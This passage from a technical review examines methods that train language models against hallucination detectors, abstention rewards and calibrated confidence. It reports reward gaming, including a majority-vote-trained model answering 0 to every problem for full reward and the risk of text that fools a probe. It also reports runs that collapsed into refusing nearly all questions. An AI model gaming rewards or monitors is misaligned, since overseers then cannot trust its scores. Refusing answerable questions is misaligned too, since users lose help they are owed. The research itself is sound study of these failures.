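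They also trained the model with parts of the reward removed. When the reward covered only formatting, 74.0% of the model's answers were wrong. Adding the score for verified reasoning raised this to 80.7%, while adding the rewards for correct, declined and wrong answers lowered it to 60.7%. The fall in wrong answers seems to come mainly from the reward for abstention and the penalty for errors, not from fact-checking the reasoning. When declining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model declined more often early in training but later returned to guessing and ended with 78.7% wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would predict this, since a guess could no longer score worse than an abstention.

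Amatya and colleagues found that models trained with the KnowRL reward could differ greatly in how often they declined to answer. In their first four runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the training questions. A fifth run followed the KnowRL paper's settings more closely, using supervised fine-tuning first and a low learning rate, and the model declined only 0.2%. Its average reward was about −0.64, although the published formula would have given it at least 0 for declining every question.

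The two-thirds rule thus predicts which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find it. Supervised fine-tuning had cut the model's refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a set of 300 questions, which left reinforcement learning few refusals to strengthen. This may explain why the fifth run never learned to refuse, even though refusing would have earned more reward. It can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four runs that collapsed into refusals also began with supervised fine-tuning, but used a learning rate ten times as high.

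The model that Ren and colleagues released also declines far more often than their paper reports. Amatya and colleagues found that it declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for the model before training. It answered two questions correctly, while the model before training answered nine. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% (9 of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (2 of 35), because the metric leaves out declined questions.

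*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy to help a model identify which questions it can answer. The method samples six answers to each training question and sorts the questions into four states using two labels. The model "has knowledge" if at least one of the six answers matches the reference, and it is "honest" if the entropy is zero, meaning that all six answers agree. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times therefore counts as "honest" but lacking knowledge, which is an odd way to describe a confident error. The training prompt includes the state in words. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus between −2 and +2 that depends on the state.

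However, this bonus depends only on the question. A correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" to the same question all receive the same bonus, so on average it cannot make any of them more probable than the others. The rest of the reward is 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, which is the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In practice, a second model predicts the total reward, and its predictions may differ from the formula, but the formula gives abstention no advantage over a wrong answer.

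Amatya and colleagues' reproduction of FAITH is consistent with this analysis. It classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset, but declined almost none of them. On SimpleQA, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 81.2% of the questions and got 15.4% wrong. After training with FAITH, it declined none and got 95.1% wrong. Nearly all of this change happened during supervised fine-tuning on short reference answers, before the model received any reward.

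The reward also contributed little to the published gains. Dong and colleagues measured the share of questions within the model's knowledge that it answered correctly. Llama-3-8B averaged 61.5% across three datasets after ordinary fine-tuning, 72.3% after fine-tuning with the states in the prompt, 73.8% after reinforcement learning, and 74.3% with a final step that corrects answers from Wikipedia. In these experiments, semantic entropy seems to have helped much more in the prompt than in the reward.

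### Agreement among samples

Unlike FAITH, which needs a reference answer for every training question, a reward for agreement can be used on any collection of questions. In the simplest version, a majority vote, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a version based on semantic entropy that groups the answers by meaning and gives higher rewards to those in more probable groups.

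In the earlier example, three of five samples name Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate, one names Fosse and one names somebody else. If each answer's reward is the share of samples that agree with it, the Murakami answers earn 0.6 each and the other two earn 0.2 each. The average reward is 0.44, so the update makes Murakami more probable and Fosse less probable. If this continues until all five samples name Murakami, the entropy is zero and every answer earns the maximum reward of 1, the same as if all five had named Fosse.

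*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general form of this result for the majority vote. As training proceeds, the probability of the answer the model already favours approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. It also reports that performance collapsed in experiments that naively optimised the majority vote.

The method can still raise accuracy without anyone supplying correct answers, because a model's most common answer is often right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time on each of seven questions. On each of three harder questions, it gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Averaged over all ten questions, a single sample is right 48% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to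 70%.

But agreement no longer helps detect the remaining errors. Before training, the most common answer had 60% agreement on the seven easier questions and 40% on the three harder ones, so a detector based on agreement could tell the two groups apart. After training, agreement is 100% on all ten, and the detector's AUROC falls to 0.5. The displayed score would also be badly calibrated, since it would imply certainty when only 70% of the answers are right.

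In this example, the developer could reach the same 70% without changing the weights, by sampling many answers at deployment and returning the most common one. This takes more computation per question, but the amount of agreement among the samples remains informative, and the developer can show it to users.

Real training can fail more severely than in the example. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, the model had learned to give 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, in its reasoning but still answered 0. All the samples agreed, so each earned the full reward of 1.0. A detector based on agreement would give these answers the lowest possible hallucination score.

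*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* acknowledges that a model could exploit a reward for low entropy by settling on confident wrong answers. To reduce this risk, its method leaves out questions with very high entropy, where the answers are too unreliable to learn from, and those with very low entropy. The Murakami question would probably still pass this filter because its entropy is near the middle of the range, even though its most common answer is wrong.

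Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats across samples when a developer only displays the score, but the share of such errors does not grow. Training the model on agreement between its samples makes inconsistent errors consistent, so semantic entropy can no longer catch them.

### Stated confidence

A model can also state a probability that its answer is right. Rewarding high confidence would only teach the model to state higher probabilities. Rewarding only correct answers does not keep the stated probability calibrated either, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

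Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a reward that makes honesty the best policy:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts.

Suppose the model's answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.7, its reward is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If it states a confidence of 1, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.40. Understating confidence also lowers the average reward, since stating 0.5 gives 0.45.

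If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when the model states the true probability, q = p. The average reward is then p², so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate point for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. With that point, this strategy earns 0, which is less than the average for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

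The logarithmic score does not work in this combination. It gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, which also makes the true probability the best confidence to state. But a model would earn more from a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, than from an honest answer with an even chance of being right, which averages 0.5 + log 0.5, or −0.19. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

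In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use the logarithmic score to reward a model's stated confidence. The model writes its answer first, and the training algorithm treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence that follows. This removes any incentive to answer badly, though the updates still change weights that the model uses to write its answers. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 63% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. Its confidence, stated on a scale from 0 to 10, had a calibration error of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.59. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training improved calibration substantially, including on tasks the model had not trained on.

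Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared their reward with an ordinary reward for correctness. They also added detectors to the model trained with the ordinary reward, using a probe and a separate classifier of the same size as the model. The unfamiliar tasks in the table are six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science questions.

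| Reward in training | Source of the confidence score | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The model's own statement | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness | Probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness | Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
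| Correctness and Brier score | The model's own statement | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone seems to have stated near-certainty almost every time. It was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and its calibration error was also 0.37, as would happen if it always stated full confidence. Its calibration error also matched its error rate on the unfamiliar tasks, where it was wrong 46% of the time. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

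The probe and the classifier are deployment-time detectors, so the table also compares the two uses of a score. On HotpotQA, the classifier did nearly as well as the model trained to state its confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, the classifier's calibration error was only slightly higher, but it was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, both methods had a calibration error of 0.10 on familiar problems, and the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained model was again better calibrated, with an error of 0.25 against 0.33. Training the model to state its confidence therefore does not always produce a better score, but it avoids running a second large model for every answer.

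Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt, which asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues gave this prompt to the model trained only on correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA barely fell, from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model trained with the Brier score, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The analysis therefore helps a little, but answers averaged 249 tokens with it and 113 without it.

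This method trains the model to produce the score that users later see. KnowRL's reward sets a threshold in advance, but here the developer doesn't have to choose one, because a user who sees "60%" can decide whether that is good enough. A developer who prefers abstention can still hide every answer scored below 67% and change the cutoff later without retraining.

Users cannot tell when the model's stated confidence stops being reliable. On unfamiliar tasks, it was off by 21 points on average, seven times as much as on HotpotQA, but a stated 80% looks the same in both cases. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. The total should not exceed 100%, since only one answer could be right. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to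 contradictory answers.

The quality of the grading in training also limits how good the stated probability can be. Damani and colleagues counted a HotpotQA answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so they marked correct answers in different words as wrong. The model therefore learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. This makes little difference when the grader is nearly always right. If the grader were a claim checker that often rejected true claims, the model would learn to understate its confidence in them.

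### Reliability labels in long answers

A single probability is of little use for a biography with thirty claims, some of which the model knows well and others not at all. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to judge the parts of a long answer separately. Before giving its final answer, the model writes out intermediate steps and labels each one as reliable or unreliable. The final answer should then rely on the reliable steps and leave out or soften the rest.

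To create the training examples, they ran VERISCORE on each step of a model's reasoning and labelled it by the share of its claims that the search results supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to match the labels, without adding anything new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average VERISCORE from 67.8% to 79.8%. They fine-tuned models on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers from about 5,000 prompts. For smaller models, they added a second stage in which a stronger model guided the smaller model's predictions token by token. The detector's scores serve as a training signal here by shaping the training text instead of acting as a reward.

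The table gives averages over five long-answer benchmarks. The score combines factual precision with recall, which compares the number of supported claims with the number expected for that kind of question.

| Model | Before training | Training to abstain | VERISCORE reward | Binary reward | Reliability labels | Labels and stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
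| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | – |

Training with reliability labels did better than either fact-checking reward on all four models. The rewards helped Llama-3.1-8B by more than six points but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the binary reward greatly reduced hallucination on the same two Qwen models. The results are compatible because they measured only the share of unsupported claims, while the combined score also penalises an answer for leaving out correct information.

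The combined score also penalizes abstention, since an answer that declines contains no supported claims and scores 0. The very poor result for training to abstain is therefore partly due to the choice of metric. Still, declining to write a whole biography because some details are uncertain leaves out the details the model could have given correctly, and labelling the steps separately avoids this.

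The gains from the labels are uncertain for two reasons. VERISCORE both supplied the labels and measured the results, so the models may have learned to avoid claims that VERISCORE tends to reject, including some true ones. GPT-5 wrote the target answers, so the models may also have improved partly by imitating its editing.

The labels appear in the reasoning, and the final answer contains fewer doubtful claims. As with KnowRL, the developer has chosen one threshold for everyone, here the share of claims that must be supported for a step to count as reliable. A developer could instead keep the doubtful claims in the answer and show the labels beside them.

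## Training a model together with its detector

Rewards such as VERISCORE or agreement among samples make a model more likely to write answers that score well. Developers can also train a model to make its hallucinations easier to detect. Both methods use a detector's score as a training signal, but the first pushes false claims toward better scores and the second toward worse ones.

### Lower scores and better detection

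The detector in the earlier example gave the false sentence about Murakami's Nobel Prize a score of 0.80, and a reward of one minus the score favours anything that lowers it. Training for better detection starts from a label instead. A person or another model has already marked the sentence as a hallucination, and the loss measures how far the score is from that label. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

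loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here p is the score, and y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a true claim. At a score of 0.80, the loss for the Nobel sentence is 0.22. If the score fell to 0.20, the reward would rise from 0.20 to 0.80, but the loss would also rise, to 1.61. Training on this loss therefore pushes the score towards 1. For a true claim, such as the jazz bar claim that the detector wrongly scored at 0.85, both methods push the score down.

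The methods also train on different text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and can raise its reward by making them vaguer or shorter. Detection training uses existing answers with fixed labels, so the model cannot lower its loss by padding an answer or making it vague. Changing the activations so that a false claim looks true to the detector would increase the loss. But the detection loss does not directly train the model to write fewer hallucinations.

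### A detection head inside the model

Ridder and colleagues nevertheless found that a model trained with a detection loss hallucinated much less. Their method, RAGognizer, is for models that answer questions from supplied documents. They collected Wikipedia facts with references dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the models to have learned them. A language model turned each fact into questions, which the researchers combined with passages. In about half of the 4,623 prompts, one passage contains the answer. In the rest, the passages cover similar subjects but don't contain it, so the model should decline to answer.

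Four models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Mistral-7B) answered every prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, then marked the unsupported tokens in all 18,492 answers. One person checked 100 of the answers, and the labels had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 95.4%. The researchers used 40% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

The detector is a small neural network, called a detection head, that reads the activations at the model's middle layer and scores every token. The model's original weights stay frozen. Training changes only the head and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small groups of extra weights inserted throughout the model. The loss has two parts:

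loss = next-token loss + λ · detection loss

The researchers set λ to 1. At each token of a training answer, the head estimates whether that token is a hallucination and the model predicts the next one. Training then backpropagates both errors. The next-token error affects the adapters in every layer, while the detection error enters at the middle layer, so it affects only the head and the adapters below it. The upper layers use the lower layers' activations, so a change that helps detection can also change what the model writes.

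Combining the two tasks reduces the detector's performance only slightly. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the head reached an AUROC of 0.927 in joint training and 0.931 when the researchers trained for detection alone. Moving the head to the last layer raised the AUROC to 0.937, but that version could no longer write answers.

On Llama-2-7B, joint training raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.896. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, without a detection loss, did not improve detection, and on Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the AUROC to 0.737. The effects on the answers were larger. The last two rows of the table follow from the researchers' overall refusal rate and their figure for how often the model correctly chose between answering and refusing.

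| | Llama-2-7B before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Joint training | Qwen3-4B before training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all prompts | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.3% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Hallucination rate, answerable | 43.0% | 60.9% | 15.5% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Hallucination rate, unanswerable | 70.9% | 26.8% | 11.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Refusals, answerable | 10% | 58% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
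| Refusals, unanswerable | 36% | 75% | 87% | 87% | 92% |

### How much comes from refusing

After joint training, Llama-2-7B refused 45.2% of all prompts, up from 23.0%. All the additional refusals were on unanswerable prompts, where refusing is correct. If each one replaced a hallucinated answer, they would account for about 25 of the 44 percentage points by which the overall hallucination rate fell. On answerable prompts, the model refused less often than before and still hallucinated much less. This accounts for about 14 of the remaining points, so the additional refusals explain much of the improvement but not all of it.

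The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is harder to interpret. The ordinarily fine-tuned model seems to hallucinate on 60.9% of answerable prompts, more than before training, but it also refused to answer 58% of them. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (2024), an earlier dataset by two of the same researchers, counts a response without a clear answer as a hallucination if the documents contain the answer. If the newer dataset follows the same rule, nearly all of the 60.9% are needless refusals, and the model gave unsupported answers to only about 2.5% of answerable prompts, compared with about 12% for the jointly trained model. Ordinary fine-tuning would then have failed by making the model refuse too often, not by making it invent more. The jointly trained model would still be far more useful, because it answered 96% of answerable prompts and the other model only 42%.

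The two models also seem to have learned from different text. Ordinary fine-tuning used the reference answers. The formula for joint training applies both losses to the same labelled answers. The four original models wrote these answers, some of which contain hallucinations. Llama-2-7B may therefore have learned partly by imitating answers from the newer models. Training on the same answers with λ set to 0 would separate this effect from the effect of the detection loss, but Ridder and colleagues kept λ fixed. The whole procedure greatly reduced hallucinations in Llama-2-7B, but the experiment does not show how much the detector contributed.

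Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, also had an unusual amount of room to improve. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, already refused 87% of the unanswerable prompts before training, and its hallucination rate fell by only two points. The researchers did not try ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B.

All of these hallucination rates come from questions with supplied documents. Ridder and colleagues also tested detection on questions about well-known subjects, with and without a document. The head on Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.961 when the document agreed with common knowledge, 0.938 when the document contradicted it, and only 0.693 when there was no document. The probe that Obeso and colleagues had trained on labels from web searches did slightly better without a document, at 0.723, and worse with a contradictory one, at 0.851. Each detector did better than the other on the kind of error labeled in its training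 data. Ridder and colleagues did not measure whether joint training makes a model invent fewer facts when it answers from memory, as in the Murakami example. They also did not check the trained models on general benchmarks, although at least 98% of the answers on their own test remained well formed and relevant.

### Better detection with almost the same answers

Obeso and colleagues also trained adapters together with a probe, but they wanted the model's writing to stay the same. Their probe reads a layer near the top of the model, and the adapters sit in the layers below it. The training labels cover whole phrases, but the error may be in only part of one, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Early in training, the loss pushes up the score of every token in a hallucinated phrase. Later, only the highest score in each phrase counts, so one high-scoring token is enough to mark a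 phrase as a hallucination, and every token in a supported phrase must score low.

They combined this detection loss with a penalty:

loss = (1 − w) · detection loss + w · penalty

The version they recommend uses the KL divergence from the original model as the penalty. They also tried the ordinary next-token loss. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rates, judged by GPT-4.1, compare the modified model with the original on general prompts. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

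| Training | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, w = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, w = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, w = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |

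Without a KL penalty, detection improved but the model became noticeably worse on every other measure. A very small penalty did not restore the quality of its answers. At a weight of 0.5, quality returned to its original level and the probe kept about nine tenths of the improvement in AUROC. The 52.8% win rate at this weight is probably not a real improvement over the original model. Differences of a few points mean little, since the win rate was 46.3% at a weight of 0.9999, where the adapters should hardly change the model.

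These results make Ridder and colleagues' explanation that RAGognizer reduces hallucinations by separating activations more clearly at the middle layer less convincing. Obeso and colleagues got better separation with almost no change in the model's output, and a model that writes almost the same text presumably hallucinates about as often, so better separation does not by itself reduce hallucinations. RAGognizer has no KL penalty, and its next-token loss restrains the model less than such a penalty would, so training could change the answers more.

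Obeso and colleagues noticed that some answers became more cautious when the penalty was weak. Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match, as it had before training, but now added that it could not confirm the name. Llama-3.1-8B cited studies on collagen for arthritis, then stated in its reference list that it could not find them. These are selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how often this happened. They saw this caution only with the probe on the final layer, and their main experiments placed it on a different layer.

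The improvement in detection was useful but modest. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, training the adapters raised the AUROC from 0.867 to 0.905. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported items, the probe's recall of hallucinations rose from 65% to 72%. On mathematics problems, the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.875, but recall at the same false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 65%.

A developer may be able to get a similar improvement without changing the model. Liang and Wang kept Qwen2.5-7B frozen and replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which raised the AUROC on long answers from 0.902 to 0.953. These figures may be unreliable, because the accuracy column in their table repeats the AUROC values exactly. Their linear probe also scored higher than the 0.895 that Obeso and colleagues got with an adapter-based probe for the same model, so the two sets of experiments are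 not directly comparable.

Another option is to train the adapters in a copy of the model and use the copy only as a detector, which would leave the original model's answers unchanged. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked nearly as well on answers from other models, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. However, the copy would have to process every answer, which takes more computation than reading the activations of the model that wrote it.

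Detection training also needs far less fact-checking than a claim-checker reward. Labelling an answer cost Obeso and colleagues about $0.70, but they could reuse the labels for a new probe or even a different model. Training the adapters for Llama-3.1-8B took less than two hours on one GPU. The team published its labelled answers, and other researchers have since used a probe trained on them as a reward, where a lower probe score means a higher reward.

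Obeso and colleagues measured detection on answers from the original models, before joint training, and Ridder and colleagues seem to have done the same. This matters little if a KL penalty keeps the answers nearly unchanged. But Llama-2-7B writes quite different answers after joint training with RAGognizer, so the detector's AUROC of 0.896 may not apply to the hallucinations the trained model still produces, which are the ones a user would need it to catch.

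### Using the detector to guide a revision

In these experiments, the detector affects the model only through the loss. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FaithRS, a system that gives the model the detector's findings in words and lets it try again. FaithRS answers questions about satellite and aerial images. Here a hallucination is a claim that the image does not support, such as a description of a swing where there is none.

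During training, the model first writes its reasoning and an answer. A separate detector then reports whether the reasoning contains a hallucination, what kind it is, and what the image shows instead. If the detector finds nothing, the model keeps its draft. If it finds a hallucination and the answer is wrong, the model rewrites both the reasoning and the answer. If it finds a hallucination but the answer is right, the model is told to correct the reasoning and keep the answer. The detector then scores the final version.

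This trains the model to get a lower detector score, because 20% of the reward depends on the detector's verdict on the final version and another 20% on the improvement over the draft. Another 40% is for a correct answer, and the remaining 20% depends on the format and on keeping a correct answer correct during revision.

Liu and colleagues tracked the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, as it trained on difficult questions. The share of first drafts containing a hallucination fell only from about 90% to 80%, while the share of final versions containing one fell from between 85% and 90% to below 10%. The repair rate rose from below 10% to above 90%. The model learned to correct hallucinations after the detector described them, but it learned much less about avoiding them.

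This is unsurprising given the design of the training. The loss covers only the final version, so when the model revises a draft, training does not directly correct the draft itself. The reward also favours repairing a bad draft over writing a good one. A correct first draft without hallucinations earns a total of 0.87, because it gets half of the reward for improvement and 70% of the reward for not spoiling the answer. A draft with a wrong answer and a severe hallucination earns the full 1.00 if the model repairs both. A faultless first draft can therefore score below the average of the eight attempts at a question and become less probable.

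The repair rates probably overstate what users would get. They were measured on the training questions by the same detector that supplied the reward, so some repairs may have passed the detector without fixing the error. The detector agreed with the reference labels on 88.7% of its own test examples. It was also given the correct answer to each question, and choosing between a full and a partial rewrite requires knowing whether the draft's answer is right. Neither the correct answer nor that knowledge is available when a user asks a new question.

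On four separate benchmarks that measure correct answers rather than hallucinations, supervised fine-tuning raised the smallest model's average from 47.3% to 56.4%, and reinforcement learning with the detector then raised it to 58.9%. For the model with 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning added 2.8 points. The largest model, with 9 billion, gained 3.3 points on average from the whole procedure but lost 4.6 points on one benchmark.

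Most of the measured drop in hallucinations came from repair, so a developer who trained a model this way and then removed the detector would lose most of the improvement. To keep it, the developer would have to check every draft with a second model, a version of the detector that doesn't need the correct answer. Users would have to wait for a rewrite whenever the detector found a problem.

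## Internal probes as rewards: two experiments with opposite results

A probe can score a long answer from one pass through a model, so it can supply rewards much faster than a claim checker. But unlike joint training, which relies on fixed labels, a reward based on the probe's score also reinforces answers that the probe wrongly scores as accurate.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes to train a model to repair its own false claims. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) rewarded a small model with a probe that recognised correct arithmetic almost perfectly, but the model became much worse at arithmetic.

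### Two probes for finding errors and two for grading repairs

Prasad and colleagues applied their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model wrote four long answers to each of about 21,000 factual prompts from a collection that Obeso and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out about five million checkable items in these answers and looked them up on the web. It found support for 65.5% of them and labelled 22.9% as unsupported. The rest had too little evidence or received different labels on two separate checks.

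The researchers trained two probes on these labels. The localisation probe marks where each checkable item begins and ends, and the classification probe estimates the probability that the item is a hallucination. Together they form a monitor that flags an item if this probability is at least 0.7.

When a claim is flagged, the model receives a separate prompt to keep, correct or retract it, and to write a short continuation that does so. Given 1.14 million unsupported claims, the untrained model kept 39.5% of them, and only 14.7% of its graded corrections fixed the error. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. The researchers then trained two more probes to predict those grades, and only these two probes supply the reward. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding another. The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction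 withdraws the part of the claim that was wrong.

In one published example, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission blocked that merger in 2019. The trained model then added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the user should check the source. Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction.

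During training, the model makes 32 attempts to repair each flagged claim. The original Gemma first checks whether each attempt is readable and specific. An unreadable attempt gets a reward of −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. A correction that passes gets the correction probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction gets at most about 0.62, because withdrawing a claim is easier than replacing it with a true one. An adjustable penalty also pushes the share of retractions towards 40% of repairs. Keeping the claim gets 0. The answer that contained the error receives no reward of its own.

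### Why the probes read a frozen copy

The researchers pass the text of the model they are training through a frozen copy of the original Gemma. They compute the reward by running the probes on the copy's activations rather than on those of the model being trained.

If the probe had been run on the trained model's own activations, training could have changed them until the probe gave a bad repair a high score, even though its wording was the same. With a frozen copy, the same text always produces the same activations and reward, so the model can only raise its reward by writing something different.

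The frozen copy doesn't protect against text that fools the probe. A wrong correction in a style that the probe associates with good corrections can still earn a high reward. The readability and specificity checks may remove some of this text, but they don't test whether it is factually correct.

### Where the 58% comes from

The original model produced 17.5 hallucinations per answer on the test prompts. After training, it produced 15.8 without help from the monitor. This 10% reduction comes from the changed weights. It was a side effect, since the reward covered only the repairs. The model did not achieve it by saying less, as the average number of checkable items per answer barely changed, from 63.6 to 63.4.

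The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, comes from inserting the repairs into the text while the model is still writing. Hallucinations fall to 9.6 per answer, even before subtracting the repaired ones. Once a correction is in the text, the model is less likely to build on the original error, and it may also become more cautious. These answers contained about four fewer checkable items, but at the previous error rate this would explain only about one of the six hallucinations avoided.

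The repairs themselves account for the last 13 percentage points of the reduction. They fix about 3.1 hallucinations per answer but also make false about 0.9 true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. This net reduction of 2.2 errors leaves 7.4 unresolved per answer, 58% fewer than at the start.

The untrained model also improved when the researchers gave it the same monitor. The figures below are averages of their three runs, and the error counts include true claims that a repair turned into errors.

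| Model | Monitor and repairs in the text | Repairs sampled per flag | Unresolved errors per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | no | – | 17.5 | – |
| Trained | no | – | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained | yes | 1 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained | yes | 1 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained | yes | 32 | 7.4 | 58% |

The monitor without training therefore reduced hallucinations about three times as much as training without the monitor. Combining them reduced hallucinations by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the trained model was much better at using a flag. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, just inserting the untrained model's repairs into the text prevented 24.9% of hallucinations. A developer who trained a model this way and then removed the monitor to save computation would keep only the 10% reduction.

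The reduction is also much smaller if the system stores the repairs separately and leaves the answer unchanged. Even with the trained model, it is 31% with one attempt at each repair and about 33% with 32 attempts.

Reinforcement learning seems to have worked better than direct fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma directly on the examples used for the two reward probes, hallucinations fell by 39% with the monitor and did not change without it. They ran this comparison only once. In an earlier version of the project, they had used Gemma's written ratings of its own repairs as the reward, and the model ended up hallucinating more.

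Probes on Gemma's activations identified good repairs better than Gemma's written ratings did. Using the probes to choose among 256 repairs from the untrained model raised the share of caught hallucinations handled correctly from 17% to 34%. Using the ratings raised it to 22%. The trained model handled 52% correctly with a single attempt, so training helped more than choosing among 256 of the untrained model's attempts.

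### Repairs to claims that were true

After training, the monitor had a precision of 88% and a recall of 61% on answers without inserted repairs. The published counts imply about 90% and 62% for the untrained model, so the monitor's performance had hardly changed. This may be because the researchers never rewarded the model for changing the monitor's score. With repairs in the text, precision was 85% and recall 56%, so the monitor missed 44% of the hallucinations that remained. The trained model fixed or correctly retracted 58% of the hallucinations the monitor caught.

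Training made the model worse at handling false alarms. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model kept the claim about 38% of the time. The trained model almost never did, and in several test runs it kept none. The model learned to treat every flag as proof of an error because the reward gives nothing for keeping a claim. Rewarding the model for keeping true claims might prevent this, but Prasad and colleagues did not test such a reward.

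At 85% precision, the damage was smaller than the benefit, and the 58% figure already accounts for it. The damage could still be severe in an individual answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model first corrected one of its statements about the case and later said it did not know of any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. The researchers found such breakdowns in about 3% of answers. They expect that a stronger model and training with repairs already in the text would solve the problem.

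### Cost, side effects and a single grader

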